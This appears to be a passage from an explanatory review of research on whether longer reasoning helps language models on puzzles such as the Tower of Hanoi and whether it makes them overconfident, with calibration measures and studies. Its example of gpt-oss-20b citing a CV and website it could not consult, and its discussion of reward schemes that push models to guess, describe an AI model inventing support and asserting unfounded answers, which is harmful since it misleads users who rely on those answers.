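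Longer reasoning seems to have done harm only on the smallest puzzles, where Claude's chains often contained the correct solution early on, followed by wrong ones. With five to seven disks, the solutions became slightly more accurate later in the chain, and with eight or more, hardly any were correct. The collapse on large puzzles therefore shows a limit to what longer reasoning achieved, not that it made correct answers worse.

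As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the exact method in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out. In theory, a chain with one step for each move is enough for such a task, so the models were not failing for lack of serial depth.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment's design caused much of the failure. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes over 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. Some models also cut their lists short, with a note that the full answer would be too long. More seriously, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and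 colleagues marked the models wrong for not solving it.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, since programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and on the web.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. The main result held because most of the failures had occurred on smaller puzzles. A tower of eight disks takes 255 moves to solve, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the token limit, but suggested that the models had stopped early because they misjudged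 how much they could write. That could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start. Models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The revised paper also tested whether random token selection caused the decline. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles when it always chose the most likely token, but solved 18.2% of them with the usual randomness. Small errors accumulating over many moves can explain part of the decline, but a fixed chance of error per move doesn't fit all of the data, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but made none in the first 100 moves with 10.

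Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, so neither the output limit nor the length of any one chain can fully explain the failures. One possible explanation is that the model is less familiar with positions in the middle of a solution than with the usual starting position. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

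The river puzzle gave the opposite result when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which can require up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model, and a long solution can be easy if the same pattern repeats.

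A larger system can also complete a long procedure that a single chain fails to finish. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied MAKER, a system that combines many calls to language models, to the Tower of Hanoi. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, so even a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail without some way of catching its errors.

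Nobody seems to have repeated all four of Apple's puzzles on models released in 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from a different task in which two frontier models had to work through circuits exactly. Without tools, each model was right in only 3 of 100 cases at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one was right once in 100 cases and the other never, although every attempt ran to completion. When the models could write and run code, accuracy over long sequences was 88%, with failed runs counted as wrong. So these stronger models could still lose track of a long exact procedure when they had to carry it out in text, but they could usually write a program to do it.

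## Whether longer reasoning makes models too confident

A wrong answer does less harm if the model also reports low confidence in it. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write it as

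ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share that are right and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers and gets four of them right (80%). It is 70% confident in the other five and gets two right (40%). The model is therefore overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first bin and 30 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

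A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. If it were 60% confident in each of ten answers and got six right, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the four wrong answers. Some studies therefore measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers also measure confidence in different ways across studies. They may ask the model for a percentage, use the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, or generate several answers and count how many agree.

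### How a guess can turn into a conviction

If a model guesses early in its reasoning that something happened in 2005, later passes can attend to that guess, and sentences that fit it become more likely. By the end, the chain may contain several apparent reasons to think the date is 2005, all of which depend on the original guess.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a simple model of this in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. The first few tokens fix a hypothesis, the rest of the chain tends to support it, and confidence grows with the amount of support. Accuracy depends only on that first hypothesis, so confidence rises as the chain gets longer while accuracy stays the same. They acknowledge that real language models can switch to a different hypothesis partway through.

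Their experiment adds little support for the theory. It used 47 trick questions, and they tested only one model at several token budgets, a small one with 8 billion parameters. Its ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.015 as the budget grew from about 128 to 2,048 tokens, the opposite of what the theory predicts for long chains. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The ECE can never be smaller than that difference, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same answers.

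Much better evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) scored how well the probability of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than a random order and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 without a reasoning chain and 0.141 with one. When they masked every mention of the final answer in the chain and measured the probability of the same answer again, the score rose to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

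So much of the damage came from the model reading its own conclusion. Once a chain has stated that an object is 3 inches long, "3" is easy to predict as the answer, even if that length is wrong. This kind of confidence tends to rise suddenly. In the chains that Scalena and colleagues studied, the largest single rise in the answer's probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

### Signs of growing overconfidence

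In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the confidence level the reports gave each one (low, medium, high or very high). The model's predictions were 6% too confident on average with no reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about causes of cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

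But this test compares the confidence level the model gives a statement with the level experts gave it, which isn't calibration in the usual sense. A model might label a finding "very high confidence" while being quite unsure of that label. The quoted rise also covers only short chains, although the experiment went up to 24,576 tokens.

Mei and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate their confidence in their own answers at three depths of reasoning. On the science questions of GPQA, going from the lowest to the highest depth raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more.

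They also measured ECE on only the questions that a model got wrong at every depth. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so both became more confident in wrong answers. But a model can do this without becoming overconfident overall. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with short reasoning and 60 with long reasoning, and its confidence in every answer rises from 50% to 60%. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet it has become more confident in the 40 answers that stayed wrong. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence because it includes the right answers too.

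Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured confidence by whether models chose to answer. They told most of their 14 models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned over eight times as long on SimpleQA, the share of questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points. It had declined to answer 95% of the newly wrong questions when it reasoned for less time.

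In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when an organisation had honoured a researcher. It gave up after a little reasoning, but with more it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Along the way it referred to the researcher's CV and a list on a website, though it couldn't look up either.

Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appear 17.2% of the way through longer chains, compared with 45.7% in shorter ones. Because the longer chains are more than eight times as long, the model probably still generates more tokens before its first guess. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the model spends longer with a wrong answer in its context than that it guesses sooner.

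Longer reasoning didn't affect every model this way. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, for about nine in ten of the errors they avoided, the models declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

### Signs of better calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical results to three decimal places, probably a copying error, so the exact count is uncertain.)

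Comparing different models cannot isolate the chain's effect, so Yoon and colleagues also followed confidence within each chain. They cut the chain off after each tenth of its length and had the model give an answer and a confidence level. For the reasoning models, calibration improved fairly steadily towards the end of the chain, even on factual questions where accuracy hardly changed. In one example, a model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose after another fact about Cleisthenes appeared in the chain, fell after Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after he was ruled out.

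To find out which parts of the chain mattered, they edited the chains of a 32-billion-parameter model and had it answer again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| What the model could read | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Its full chain | 72.7 | 0.042 |
| No reasoning about its own confidence | 72.2 | 0.063 |
| No hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6 | 0.109 |
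| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1 | 0.161 |
| No chain | 69.7 | 0.150 |

After the alternatives were removed, the chain supported only one answer, and the model was about as badly calibrated as with no chain. This fits well with the masking experiment. A chain inflates confidence when it only repeats a conclusion, but it can correct confidence when it also contains reasons for doubt. Removing the alternatives also shortened the chain, so this edit alone can't show whether content or length made the difference. But when Yoon and colleagues forced the models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve, which suggests that content matters more.

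Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied problems with many solutions, such as finding every group of numbers in a list that adds up to a target. They defined overconfidence as being too sure that the list of solutions is complete. On a timetabling task, models with short reasoning chains had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78, and models with long chains had an ECE at least 0.18 lower. Longer chains were also associated with lower confidence.

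Two of their three comparisons were between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only the third compared the same model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning on and off. But they also interrupted long chains at several points and found that further rounds of reflection raised the share of solutions found and lowered confidence. Even with its reasoning on, Qwen3-8B still found only about 10% of the possible timetables and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77.

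### Questions the model can work out and facts it has to recall

Reasoning can produce evidence on a problem such as the one about sums, but it can't produce a stranger's birthday in the same way. Each new solution to the sums problem shows that the earlier list was incomplete, and the model can check the solution by addition.

Zhao and colleagues make this precise for facts that follow no pattern. Let A be the right answer to a question, and let m be the number of equally likely candidates. The model can only reason with what training left in its weights, so its chain can't contain more information about A than the weights do. If that information is I, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

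1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday with 366 candidates and no information, this gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. Blind guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem limits accuracy but not confidence, since a model with no information can still output "I don't know". Longer reasoning does harm here only if it makes the model more likely to answer.

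An experiment with GPT-5 mini fits this account. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Lacombe and colleagues also saw a large gain from search, from 45.0% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the statements they tested come from published reports that print the labels, so the model may have found the labels by searching.

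Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions too, so recall can't be the whole explanation. Their models answered about 70% to 80% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and therefore had often learned relevant facts. SimpleQA questions are much more obscure, and a model that has learned nothing relevant can only add invented facts. The important difference may be how much the model has learned about the subject. Calibration training on mathematics also doesn't necessarily help with factual questions. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B was well calibrated on competition problems after such training but still poorly calibrated on factual questions.

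### Natural length, forced length and the way of asking

Yoon and colleagues compared earlier and later points in the same chain, while Mei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mostly compared different effort settings. An effort setting can change a model's willingness to answer as well as the length of its reasoning. A reasoning model rarely has to answer before it has finished, so its confidence may be unusually poor when its chain is cut short, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

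Correlations between length and confidence are even weaker evidence. Like Guan and colleagues, Welch and colleagues found that longer chains go with lower confidence. Hard questions probably cause both, just as they make long answers look less accurate. Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily make models less confident. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra material in the prompt shortened models' reasoning, yet the models gave their solutions the maximum confidence score more often.

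Changing how confidence is measured can even reverse the result. The table shows Welch and colleagues' ranking scores on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and a version of it trained to reason.

| Measure of confidence | No chain | Prompted chain | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
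| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Reasoning seems to ruin the model's ability to recognize its own errors when judged by token probabilities alone, but to greatly improve it when judged by agreement between answers. Agreement is less affected by the model reading its own conclusion, because each answer comes from a separate chain. If ten chains each reach a different date, every answer looks certain on its own, but comparing them shows that they disagree.

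A rise in stated confidence may also partly reflect a greater readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, and this was also true of four reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues' results may partly reflect the same readiness, since they counted attempts and did not ask the models how likely they were to be right.

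Mei and colleagues gave a finished chain to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to rate the answer. With a neutral request, the average ECE rose slightly. When they asked the copy to look for flaws, ECE fell for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but rose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same chain can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on how the model is told to read it.

### Guessing in current models

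The strongest current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. In November 2026, the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) board, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at high effort. If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon about two.

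Argon's result shows that a model can run at a high reasoning setting and still rarely guess. But the gap between 59% and 4% doesn't show how reasoning length affects guessing, because the models also differ in training, knowledge and effort settings. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, since it leaves out those the model got right.

Training and grading may contribute more to overconfidence than the length of reasoning does. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. An outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else has the same effect, because a guess can never score worse than "I don't know".

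Comparing one model at several effort levels would come closer to isolating the effect of length. In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis board gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the one-point drop could come from one fewer right answer in 100 and no change in wrong ones, or from five more right and six more wrong.
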